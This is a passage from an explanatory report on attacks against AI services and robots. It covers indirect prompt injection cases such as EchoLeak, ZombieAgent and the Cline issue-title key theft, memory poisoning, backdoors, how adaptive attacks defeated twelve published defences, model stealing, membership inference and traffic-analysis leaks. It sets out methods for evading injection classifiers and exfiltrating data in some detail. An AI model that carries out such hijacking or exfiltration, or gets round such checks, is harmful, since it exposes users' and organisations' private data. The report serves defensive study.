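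In some formats, a malicious model file can install ordinary malware as soon as it is opened. Python's pickle format, long a common way to save models, allows this because its files can include instructions that the computer carries out while opening them. Newer formats such as safetensors prevent this by storing only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. They don't prevent backdoors, which are also stored as numbers.

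Software suppliers have several ways to show what they are delivering, and developers can apply them to models:

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents | The file matches the one whose fingerprint the buyer already trusts | Whether the original was safe |
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key approved exactly this file | Whether the signer was honest, or knew what was in the training data |
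| Provenance record | Which data, code and earlier models the builder declares as sources | Whether the declaration is complete and the data clean |
| Component inventory | Which models, adapters, datasets and programs the supplier lists in a product | How each of them behaves |

Checking a hash or signature would reveal that a file had been swapped on a download site, provided the buyer got the trusted hash or key from somewhere else. It could also reveal that an intruder with root access had replaced a robot's model, unless the intruder had also altered the checking program. But a contractor who trained a poisoned soft prompt can still give it a valid signature, and may not know it is poisoned if the poison was in the recordings.

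An inventory helps when the attack adds a component. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* describes TrojanRobot, which inserts a malicious vision-language model between a robot's planner and its perception software. The planner's file is unchanged, so its hash still matches, but an accurate inventory would include the unauthorised model. Provenance records and inventories also help after someone discovers a backdoor. If a public dataset turns out to contain poisoned recordings, a manufacturer with good records can identify which models it used them for and which robots need an update.

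Customers who rent a model over a network have no model file to check. *Silent Sabotage* (2026) describes a provider of robot controllers that hides a malicious rule in the model's standing instructions, which the customer cannot see. A specific sequence of the robot's own actions triggers the rule, so no one has to say a word or place an object to activate it. Because the provider does not alter the model's weights, checking their hash would not reveal the attack.

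## How do outside documents and messages hijack AI services?

An AI service can receive malicious instructions even when its provider is honest and its model has no backdoor, because much of the text it reads comes from strangers. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker leaves malicious instructions in an email, a shared document or a web page for the service to read. The attacker never talks to the service and may not have an account. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls this "agent hijacking".

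The attack has several steps, and each can fail. Retrieval or a tool has to bring the attacker's text into the model's context, and the model has to treat it as an instruction. The service then needs a way to carry it out, such as a tool that sends messages or an answer that can contain web links. Suppose the home robot's owner asks about this week's appointments, and the planner fetches an invitation whose description includes an instruction to send the guest list to an outside address. The attack fails if the planner ignores that instruction or has no way to send anything. The signs that redirected drones and cars relied on the same weakness, but an email can reach thousands of people at once.

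*Not what you've signed up for* (2023) was the first systematic study of the attack, with demonstrations on purpose-built applications and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. Few services at the time could do more than answer questions, but many can now access mailboxes, files and command lines.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as their name, so an attacker can type punctuation that ends the name early, followed by a command of their own. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the name separately, so the database works out the command's structure before it fills in the name.

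A language model has no such stage, because the request and the document reach it as one sequence of tokens. Developers cannot stop the document from influencing the answer, because a summary of an email has to depend on what the email says. Some instructions in the email may be legitimate. If a colleague writes "please move Thursday's meeting to Friday", a useful assistant should mention the request and perhaps offer to act on it. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, add that programs can check structured data against a fixed format, but ordinary language has none.

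### EchoLeak: an email that could empty Copilot's context

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's data. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security research group, found that an outsider could make it leak that data by sending an employee one email. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, is known as EchoLeak. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The attack was "zero-click" because it worked when the employee later asked Copilot a question, even if they had not opened the email or followed a link.

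Aim Labs' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), explains how the email evaded a Microsoft classifier meant to block injected instructions before they reached the model. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. It also covered many everyday workplace topics, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it for an unrelated question.

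Once Copilot had retrieved the email, a stranger's text and the organisation's private data were in the same context. Copilot could search the employee's mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats. The attack could leak only what was in the context, such as the chat history and the documents fetched for the question, but the attacker used the email to ask for the most sensitive item there. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and compares it to a program with few permissions using a more powerful one to open files it cannot open itself.

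The email then made Copilot include an image in its answer, with the stolen data written into the image's web address. A browser requests images automatically, so displaying the answer was enough to send the data out. Microsoft had two controls against this. One removed outside links from answers, but it missed an alternative way of writing them. The other let the browser load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Teams service that would fetch any other address on request.

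Three controls therefore failed, two of them in ordinary web software. Fixing only the Teams service would have stopped this version of the attack. Aim Labs also found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public in June, and Microsoft said it knew of no real attack that had used it. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from outside content. They also report new options to stop Copilot from using external messages in certain contexts. These options restore a trust boundary, but Copilot may then miss a customer's email that the employee needed. In 2026 Microsoft recorded another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-42824, which let an outsider obtain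 information over a network. Microsoft said it had already fixed that flaw.

Blocking one method of stealing data can leave another available. Radware, a security company, had shown that an email could make ChatGPT's research agent add private data to a web address. OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT open only the exact addresses it was given. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) describes how Radware's Zvika Babo got around this with an attack called ZombieAgent. His email supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and the order in which ChatGPT opened them spelled out the data. OpenAI fixed this in December 2025.

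### An issue title and a publishing key

Cline is an AI coding assistant whose source code is public on GitHub, a site for sharing software. In December 2025 its developers set up an automated workflow in which Claude, Anthropic's model, sorted incoming issues (bug reports and requests). Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the workflow let Claude run commands on the computer that processed the issue. In *Post-mortem*, the company's account of what followed, Rizwan (2026) acknowledges that an attacker could put instructions in an issue's title and have Claude run them.

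The sorting workflow shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the workflow that published new versions of Cline every night. An attacker could use the sorting workflow to plant files in the cache, and the publishing workflow would later load them while it had access to the keys for publishing Cline. The sorting workflow may have looked harmless because it could not change Cline's code.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no response. He published it on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but someone deleted the wrong one. On 17 February a third party used the key that still worked to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which was available for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) counts about 4,000 downloads.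 The number of machines affected may be lower, since one machine can download a program several times.

The unauthorised version did nothing malicious itself, but it installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Rizwan says OpenClaw poses no security risk, but this seems to understate the danger, because the agent has full access to the computer and the owner did not ask for it.

The theft of the key is confirmed, but the role of prompt injection is slightly less certain. The blog report says the thief obtained the key through an issue title. The post-mortem describes this as a possible route and credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly workflow. According to the AI Incident Database, Khan says he tested the attack only on a copy of Cline's repository.

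Cline has stopped using AI to sort issues and says that any future automation of this kind will be read-only. It has also replaced its long-lived publishing keys with a system that links each release to a specific piece of source code. None of these changes requires the model to get better at recognising malicious text.

### False memories

An injected instruction normally stops working when the conversation ends. If the service saves it to memory, it can return weeks later, after the original document has gone. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, writes the retrieval step as

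cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is the user's request in session t, Mₜ₋₁ is the memory left by earlier sessions, ρ is the retrieval method, and cₜ is what it adds to the context. The attacker needs to influence only one earlier session. If the home robot's planner reads a malicious invitation and stores "the owner leaves the side door unlocked on Fridays", every later request about locking up could retrieve that note. By then it looks like something the planner learned from its owner.

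In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), malicious outside content led ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store invented facts about the user, which could influence answers in later sessions. The same attack texts worked across these models and different ways of managing memory. Adding warnings to the models' instructions did not consistently help, especially when attackers adapted to the warnings.

The researchers had more success with simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity while it read clean and poisoned content. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best detectors scored between 0.93 and 0.99. Detectors trained on one model and used on another scored 0.74 to 0.85. This method requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of a rented service don't have.

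Earlier studies of memory poisoning often made the attack unrealistically easy. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that many gave the attacker direct access to the memory store or the user's account. Another attack worked only if the agent saved the same text hundreds of times, so a memory system that deletes duplicates would stop it. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), the harder problem is that saving and retrieving more notes helps an agent with long tasks but also gives poisoned notes more chances to get in and resurface. The study also found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

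### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers try to stop injections in several ways. They can mark untrusted text so that the model can tell an email from its user's request. They can train the model on examples of injected instructions that it should ignore. They can also use a classifier, usually a smaller model, to block suspicious text before it reaches the main model.

A defence can look excellent if researchers test it only against old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the papers that introduced those defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

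The automated attacks ran in a loop: a program proposed attack texts, scored their success and used the best ones to write the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrote the most successful texts. In another, the team trained the attacking model itself with reinforcement learning. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants. The table covers prompt injection defences for which the team reported attack success rates.

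| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text is trusted | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injected text | All cases tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injected text | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% |
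| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

By contrast, a fixed set of older attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The team also broke two defences against jailbreaks and Data Sentinel, which checks whether a document distracts a model from repeating a secret key. The percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because the team did not test them all the same way.

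The attackers tailored their text to each defence. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's task to the model, so the attack text presented the malicious action as a necessary first step in that task. The text used against StruQ imitated the developer's instructions. The classifiers had trouble detecting attacks that resembled routine company policy, as Microsoft's had with the EchoLeak email. Blocking all such text would also block many legitimate documents.

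MELON checks for hijacking by running the model again with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the documents. If the model makes the same tool calls, they probably came from a document and not from the user. An attacker who knew this wrote text that asked for the malicious action but told the model to ignore that request when summarising.

On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants 100%. A case counted as a human success if anyone in the group broke it, so the 100% does not mean that a typical participant was better than the program.

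The attackers had plenty of computing power and, when attacking classifiers, could see how suspicious the classifier rated each text. A stranger sending an email would lack these advantages and usually gets no reply. But an attacker can often buy an account with the same service and practise on it, so the study's assumptions are less artificial than they sound. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks.

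They are also less pessimistic about training that includes a live search for new attacks, although experience with image models suggests that such training protects only against the kinds of attack the search covers. OpenAI has since tried something similar. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned to find weaknesses through self-play, so that developers could fix them before releasing other models.

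### Newer models, counted by attempt

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. It failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks, which are hidden in material that a tool supplies. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for the newer GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about 2.9% of indirect attacks still worked. The indirect rate matters more for an assistant that reads email, because attackers can hide instructions in the messages.

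These are averages per attempt, and an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an outsider who sent the home robot's owner 100 malicious invitations would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

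Several tests of Anthropic's Claude models include results for both single and repeated attempts, which can be used to check that assumption. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column shows the formula's result for the single-attempt rate.

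| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The measured rates are all lower than the formula predicts, probably because some test cases are much easier to attack than others. For example, a model might always fail in one case out of 100 and never in the other 99. Its average failure rate would be 1%, and after 100 attempts at every case, still only 1% of the cases would have failed. More generally, if attack success rates differ between cases, the formula overestimates how many cases will eventually fail.

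One attempt can also affect the next one's chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure, as the programs in *The Attacker Moves Second* do, has a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first. If a service blocks a sender after several suspicious messages, later attempts are less likely to work. The 63% figure is therefore a reasonable warning about small percentages, but it doesn't reliably predict the risk to any particular service.

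Results also depend heavily on the model's task. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but it often failed when operating a screen. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts at coding tasks, or 2.09% with added safeguards. The newer model's higher rate may reflect a harder test rather than a weaker model, so comparing figures from different reports is risky.

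The Decoder reports in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* that the success rate of prompt injection attacks on browser agents fell to zero across 129 scenarios with Opus 5. That is a large improvement, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be about 2%. OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

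The security company Gray Swan launched the most recent independent comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that within 15 attacks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon failed 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a failure rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that switches models to save money could therefore become much more vulnerable, even if it changes nothing else in its service.

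Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes, but it also does private testing for AI developers and built 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's poor result on injection at least suggests that the partnership did not get Nvidia a good score. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which also makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

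An attacker can also send one message to many people. If an email works against 1% of recipients, sending it to 10,000 people will produce about 100 victims on average. Even a defense that rarely fails may therefore not be enough for a widely used service, which is one reason for designs such as CaMeL that restrict what a model can do after an injection has succeeded.

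## What can be learned by querying or observing a model?

An attacker can learn secrets from an AI service without breaking into it or changing its behaviour. A competitor may want a copy of the model, while someone else may want to know whose records the developer trained it on or what another customer is asking it. Each of these secrets needs its own defence. Keeping the weights secret, for example, doesn't stop a model from repeating a phone number it memorised in training.

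### Recovering the last layer

Before a language model chooses its next token, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores z come from the last layer, a matrix W, which multiplies a list of internal numbers g(p) that the model has computed from the prompt p:

z = W · g(p)

W has a row for each of the l tokens and a column for each of the h internal numbers. The model's hidden width, h, is usually much smaller than l. The LLaMA models, for instance, have 32,000 tokens but hidden widths of 4,096 to 8,192.

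Suppose a toy model has three tokens, a width of 2, and a last layer W with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Three prompts give these results:

| Internal numbers (hidden from the attacker) | Scores (visible to the attacker) |
|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3) |
| (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4) |
| (4, 0) | (4, 0, 4) |

The third score in each list is always the sum of the first two, so all the lists lie on one plane. The attacker can discover this without seeing W, because the last list is a combination of the other two: (4, 0, 4) = 2.4 × (2, 1, 3) − 0.8 × (1, 3, 4). Further prompts never produce scores outside the plane. A plane has two dimensions, so the model's width is 2.

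Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied this reasoning to real models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. If the attacker collects n lists of scores as the columns of a matrix Q, then Q = W · H, where the columns of H are the hidden internal numbers. The rank of Q, its number of independent directions, can't exceed h, and with slightly more than h varied prompts it normally equals h. Because computers round numbers, the attacker estimates the rank with singular value decomposition, which measures how far the scores spread in each direction, and looks for the point where the spread drops to the level of rounding error. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the drop came at its true width of 2,048. For GPT-2 Small the method gave 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

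The scores also reveal the last layer, up to a transformation. In the toy example, the attacker can use the first two lists as the columns of a stolen matrix W̃, which equals W · G for some unknown 2 × 2 matrix G. Extra queries cannot determine G, because a model with the last layer W · G and the internal numbers G⁻¹ · g(p) would give exactly the same scores. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how to narrow G down to a rotation or reflection by fitting an ellipsoid to the scores. The scores lie on an ellipsoid because the model's final normalisation step places the internal numbers on a sphere.

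Commercial services did not return full lists of scores, but Carlini and colleagues reconstructed them a few tokens at a time by combining two features of OpenAI's interface. The interface returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and it let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a setting called logit bias. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers extracted the last layer of each of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They also measured the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting the whole last layer of one version of the model would cost about $2,000.

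This attack was the first to precisely steal any weights from a commercial language model, but it took only the last layer of each model. In LLaMA 7B, the last layer holds about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the model. The researchers saw no obvious way to reach the earlier layers and no immediate practical use for the stolen one. However, a model's width gives some indication of its total size, which developers often keep secret.

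OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The attack is about ten times cheaper when a customer can use logit bias and log-probabilities together, so a service can allow only one at a time. Hiding the log-probabilities slows the attack but doesn't stop it, because logit bias alone still reveals scores, at 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25. Replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens would stop the attack, but would also prevent some legitimate uses. Limits on the number of biased queries per prompt are harder to enforce, since an attacker can divide the work among many accounts.

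### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can imitate a model without recovering any of its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many requests x to a teacher model T and trains a student model S to give the same answers:

minimise over θ: mean of L(S_θ(x), T(x))

Here θ stands for the student's weights, and L measures how far the student's answer is from the teacher's. The student ends up with different weights, and perhaps a different design, but behaves like the teacher on the kinds of request in its training set. Developers routinely distil their own large models into ones that are cheaper to run. Distillation is unauthorised when it uses another company's service in breach of that service's terms.

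Restricting a service's outputs protects the last layer much better than it prevents distillation. Scores make training a student model more efficient, but the student can also learn from the plain text answers that customers pay for. Carlini and colleagues left open whether stealing weights through queries is more dangerous than distillation.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to US lawmakers the same month. Spreading requests over many accounts can get around a rate limit, because each account can stay under it. The provider has to notice that the accounts belong together, for example from similar requests or shared payment details.

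Outsiders can verify little of this. The provider has the account records but cannot see what a customer did with the answers, and the accused developer knows what went into its training but has reason not to disclose it. Researchers can check whether the student makes the same unusual mistakes as the teacher, or gives the teacher's name when asked for its own. But the public web now contains a lot of chatbot text, so a model could pick up these habits without its developer querying the service. The accusers also compete with the accused. Their logs may be good evidence that somebody collected answers on a large scale, but they are much weaker evidence of how much of a rival model's ability came from those answers.

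### Getting training data back out

In training-data extraction, an attacker gets a model to output something from its training data that the attacker did not already have. This works because models memorise some of their training examples, especially ones that appear many times. In 2021 researchers recovered hundreds of exact passages from GPT-2, including people's names and phone numbers, by generating large amounts of text and picking out the passages to which the model assigned unusually high probability.

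An attacker who can also tamper with training can make a model memorise a chosen secret, which an attacker limited to queries could not do. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) tested this on a model that reads images and text, with medical forms in its training data. The attacker has a copy of a patient's form without the social security number. During training, the attacker teaches the model to avoid random wrong numbers for that form, while ordinary training teaches it the right one. The model therefore memorises the real number and reveals it when later shown the incomplete form. The test targeted 100 forms at once, and the example form in the paper belongs to no real patient.

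### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular record that the attacker already has. The result can reveal private information. If a hospital trained a robot only on recordings of patients with a certain illness, an attacker who finds that someone's recording was in the training data learns that the person had that illness. Dataset owners can also use membership inference to check whether somebody trained a model on their data without permission.

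The standard method is a likelihood-ratio test. The attacker measures something about the model's response to the record, such as its loss s, and calculates

Λ(s) = p(s | the record was in the training data) / p(s | it was not)

The attacker estimates the two probabilities by training several models with the record and several without it. If their ratio, Λ, exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data. The ratio is more informative than the loss alone because a model may predict a common phrase well without having been trained on that document.

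A high threshold produces few false positives but misses many members, the records that really were in the training data. Suppose a test finds 10% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of other records. If 1% of 10,000 candidates are members, the test correctly flags 10 of the 100 members and wrongly flags about 10 of the 9,900 others. In general, if a share π of candidates are members, t is the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then

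P(member | positive) = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

In this example, a positive result is correct only about 50% of the time, despite the low false positive rate. If 10% of the candidates were members, a positive result from the same test would be correct about 92% of the time. An attacker who has good reason to suspect that a record was in the training data can therefore trust a positive result more than one who tests records at random.

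### Robot models leak more than chatbots

Robot models may be especially easy to test this way, because developers often train them repeatedly on a few hundred recordings. Luan, Liu and colleagues, in *VLALeaks*, argue that VLAs' memorisation of their training data threatens privacy and intellectual property, since robot recordings are expensive to collect. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured this leakage by fine-tuning VLAs on half of the recordings (about 200) in each of the four groups of LIBERO tasks, then trying to tell these from the other half.

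Their simplest attack gives the model the camera image and instruction from one moment of a recording and compares its action with the recorded one. A close match suggests that the model trained on that moment. Another attack runs the model on every image in a recording and measures how smoothly its actions follow one another:

smoothness = −mean of ‖âₜ − âₜ₋₁‖

where âₜ is the model's action at time t. The idea is that a model repeats familiar demonstrations more steadily than unfamiliar ones. The table shows the share of training records that each attack found with a reported false positive rate of 0.1%. The ranges cover the four groups of tasks.

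| What the attacker measures | What the attacker needs from the model | OpenVLA | π₀-fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the recorded action, one moment | Token probabilities | 1–14% | 89–99.6% |
| Difference from the recorded action, one moment | Actions only | 53–64% | 19–45% |
| Smoothness over a whole recording | Actions only | 92–100% | 0–9% |

Hiding token probabilities would protect π₀-fast somewhat but would hardly help OpenVLA, whose actions leak more about its training data than its probabilities do. A manufacturer can't hide the actions, because the robot has to carry them out. If 1% of the candidates were in OpenVLA's training data, a positive result based on a single moment would be correct about 85% of the time.

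The smoothness results are less certain than they look because Peng and colleagues used only 100 recordings from outside the training data. A false positive rate of 0.1% therefore means that none of those 100 recordings produced a false positive. The true rate could be as high as about 3%. At that rate, if 1% of candidates were members, only about a quarter of positives would be correct. The single-moment tests are much more reliable because they used 10,000 examples from outside the training data.

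These attacks also require the attacker to have the camera images from the recording and run them through the model with the original instruction, so watching the robot at work is not enough. When the researchers replaced that instruction with a generic question, an attack based on the model's confidence did little better than guessing. A visitor to the house would find this hard, but a contractor who had kept copies of the recordings could do it.

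The leak appears early in fine-tuning. Its score is the chance that the attack ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For OpenVLA on one group of tasks, the score was 0.50 before fine-tuning, 0.80 after 1,000 steps and 0.91 after 3,000. The robot's success rate also rose, from 60% at 1,000 steps to around 70% later, so stopping early to limit the leak would mean a less capable robot.

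The researchers also tried to reduce the leak in the finished model. Adding noise to the robot's actions or rounding them reduced it but made the robot perform much worse. Randomly switching off parts of the network worked better, with the robot succeeding 67% of the time. This cut the leak to 0.72, which still gives an attacker much better than even odds.

Observing a personalised robot can reveal its owner's habits without a membership test. According to Gong and colleagues, Christie and others found that anyone who has a policy fine-tuned to one person can run it and see that person's preferences in how it behaves. Christie's team proposed a secret key that switches on the personal behaviour. Without the key, the robot uses its general behaviour.

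### Weak tests on large language models

Published membership tests on large language models often appear more accurate than they are. Developers usually train these models on enormous datasets and use most documents only a few times, so a single document is harder to detect than one of 200 robot recordings. To evaluate a test, researchers also need documents that they know the developer did not use, and many chose documents written after the model's training ended. A test may then succeed by detecting newer names and dates, in which case it would give the same result even if the model had been trained on none of the documents.

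The same problem affects tests on models that read images. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) used pictures from the training data as members, and recent photographs from Flickr or images generated by DALL-E as non-members. A later check found that a simple classifier could separate the Flickr photographs with a score of 0.99 without using the model, while the best attack on the model scored only 0.71. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also found that a classifier given only the images did better than most membership inference methods. A proper comparison would draw members and non-members from the same source, as Peng's team did with its robot recordings. The team's score of 0.50 before fine-tuning is good evidence that the later leak came from training.

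Large models may still reveal what they were trained on, even though some tests for this are flawed. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a more direct signal. When a model describes the same image several times, its descriptions agree more closely if the image was in its training data. Researchers can also combine weak evidence from many documents to test whether a developer trained a model on a whole dataset. That may be enough for a publisher in a copyright dispute, but it would not tell a patient whether the model was trained on their file.

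### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let M be a training method that includes some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set R of possible resulting models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ

The number ε limits how much the two probabilities can differ, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

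The inequality also limits every membership test, including those not yet invented. A test's true positive rate can be at most e^ε times its false positive rate, plus δ. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, a test with 0.1% false positives can find at most 0.27% of members. The earlier example, with 10% true positives, would be impossible for any ε below about 4.6. But at ε = 8 the bound exceeds 100% and gives no protection at that false positive rate, so a developer who advertises differential privacy without stating ε promises very little.

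To train a model this way, developers usually limit how far each record can change the weights in one step, then add random noise to the combined change. The noise hides each record's influence but also makes the model less accurate, and limiting each record separately takes more computing power. Accuracy drops most on rare examples, because the model has to learn them from a few records whose influence the noise is meant to hide. The useful pattern can still stand out from the noise when there are millions of records, but this is much harder with only 200 robot recordings, and the noise could easily leave the robot too imprecise to pick up a glass.

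The developer also has to decide what counts as one record. If a record is one moment of a recording, the guarantee is much weaker for the whole recording, which may contain hundreds of moments. If the aim is to protect a household, a record should include everything its robot has sent. Gong and colleagues list another privacy measure, which is to keep recordings on each robot and share only weight updates. This avoids a central store of images, but the finished model can still memorise details from the recordings unless the developer also adds noise.

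### Reading a topic from encrypted traffic

Differential privacy in training does nothing for people who use the finished model. Their messages travel over the internet in encrypted form, but encryption hides the content without hiding its length:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Someone who controls a café's Wi-Fi or works for an internet provider can therefore see the size and timing of each packet, which depend partly on what the answer says.

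In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested whether this pattern reveals the topic of a conversation. They phrased a question about whether money laundering is legal in 100 ways and sent each phrasing to 28 commercial models up to 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the encrypted traffic, and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations. They held back some phrasings for testing, so the classifiers could not memorise them. On a scale where 100% means finding every target conversation without a false alarm, the best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models.

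The researchers then estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 was on the target topic. They report that for 17 models, a spy who settled for catching 20% of the target conversations would raise no false alarms. This estimate is the weakest part of the study because the test was too small to measure rare false alarms. For three of OpenAI's models, the share of flagged conversations that are on the target topic falls from 100% to 10.5% when the spy tries to catch half of the targets, and a single false alarm among about 2,300 test questions would account for that whole drop. A test of that size can't rule out a false alarm rate of 1 in 800. At that rate, a spy catching 20% of the targets would have about 60 false alarms for every conversation correctly caught. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about the estimate, but they also point out that a real spy could collect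 more training data and watch the same person over many conversations.

Providers can disguise the traffic in several ways, each with a cost:

| Defence | How it works | Classifier's score before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each message | 97.5% → 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% → 94.8% | A less smooth display |
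| Packet injection | Mixes in fake messages | 98.1% → 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

These results are for GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. Batching worked much better for most of the other models tested. OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding after the researchers contacted them. The researchers think the remaining leak is probably too small for a practical attack with current methods, although padding does not hide the timing.

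Another timing leak lets one customer learn about another's prompts. To save computing power, some services store their work on recent prompts and reuse it when a new prompt begins the same way. This makes the reply faster, so a customer who guesses at a prompt and gets a quick reply may infer that someone else recently sent a similar one. McDonald and Bar Or cite such an attack by Zheng and colleagues. A provider can prevent it by keeping a separate store for each customer, but must then repeat more work.

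The strongest defence against traffic analysis is to send packets of equal size at a constant rate, even when there is no data to send. The home robot would then have to send as much traffic while the house is empty as it does while preparing dinner. NetShaper is a compromise that adjusts the size and timing of traffic at regular intervals, with a differential privacy guarantee that limits what an observer can learn. The robot would need something similar to hide its owner's routine, because padding each message does not hide the burst of traffic when somebody asks it to lay the table. These defences protect only data in transit, not an exposed camera feed or the conversations that the manufacturer stores.

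## How does data from homes and conversations leak?

Companies usually hold images and conversations in readable form, so anyone who gets past the permission checks can read them, as can some of the people the company deliberately gives access. Most leaks therefore don't require an attacker to analyse a model's answers or the size of its messages. Gong and colleagues define robot privacy as protecting sensitive information from excessive collection, inference, retention, exposure or misuse. By that definition, a home robot can violate somebody's privacy even when every part works as designed.

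### From the camera to the training data

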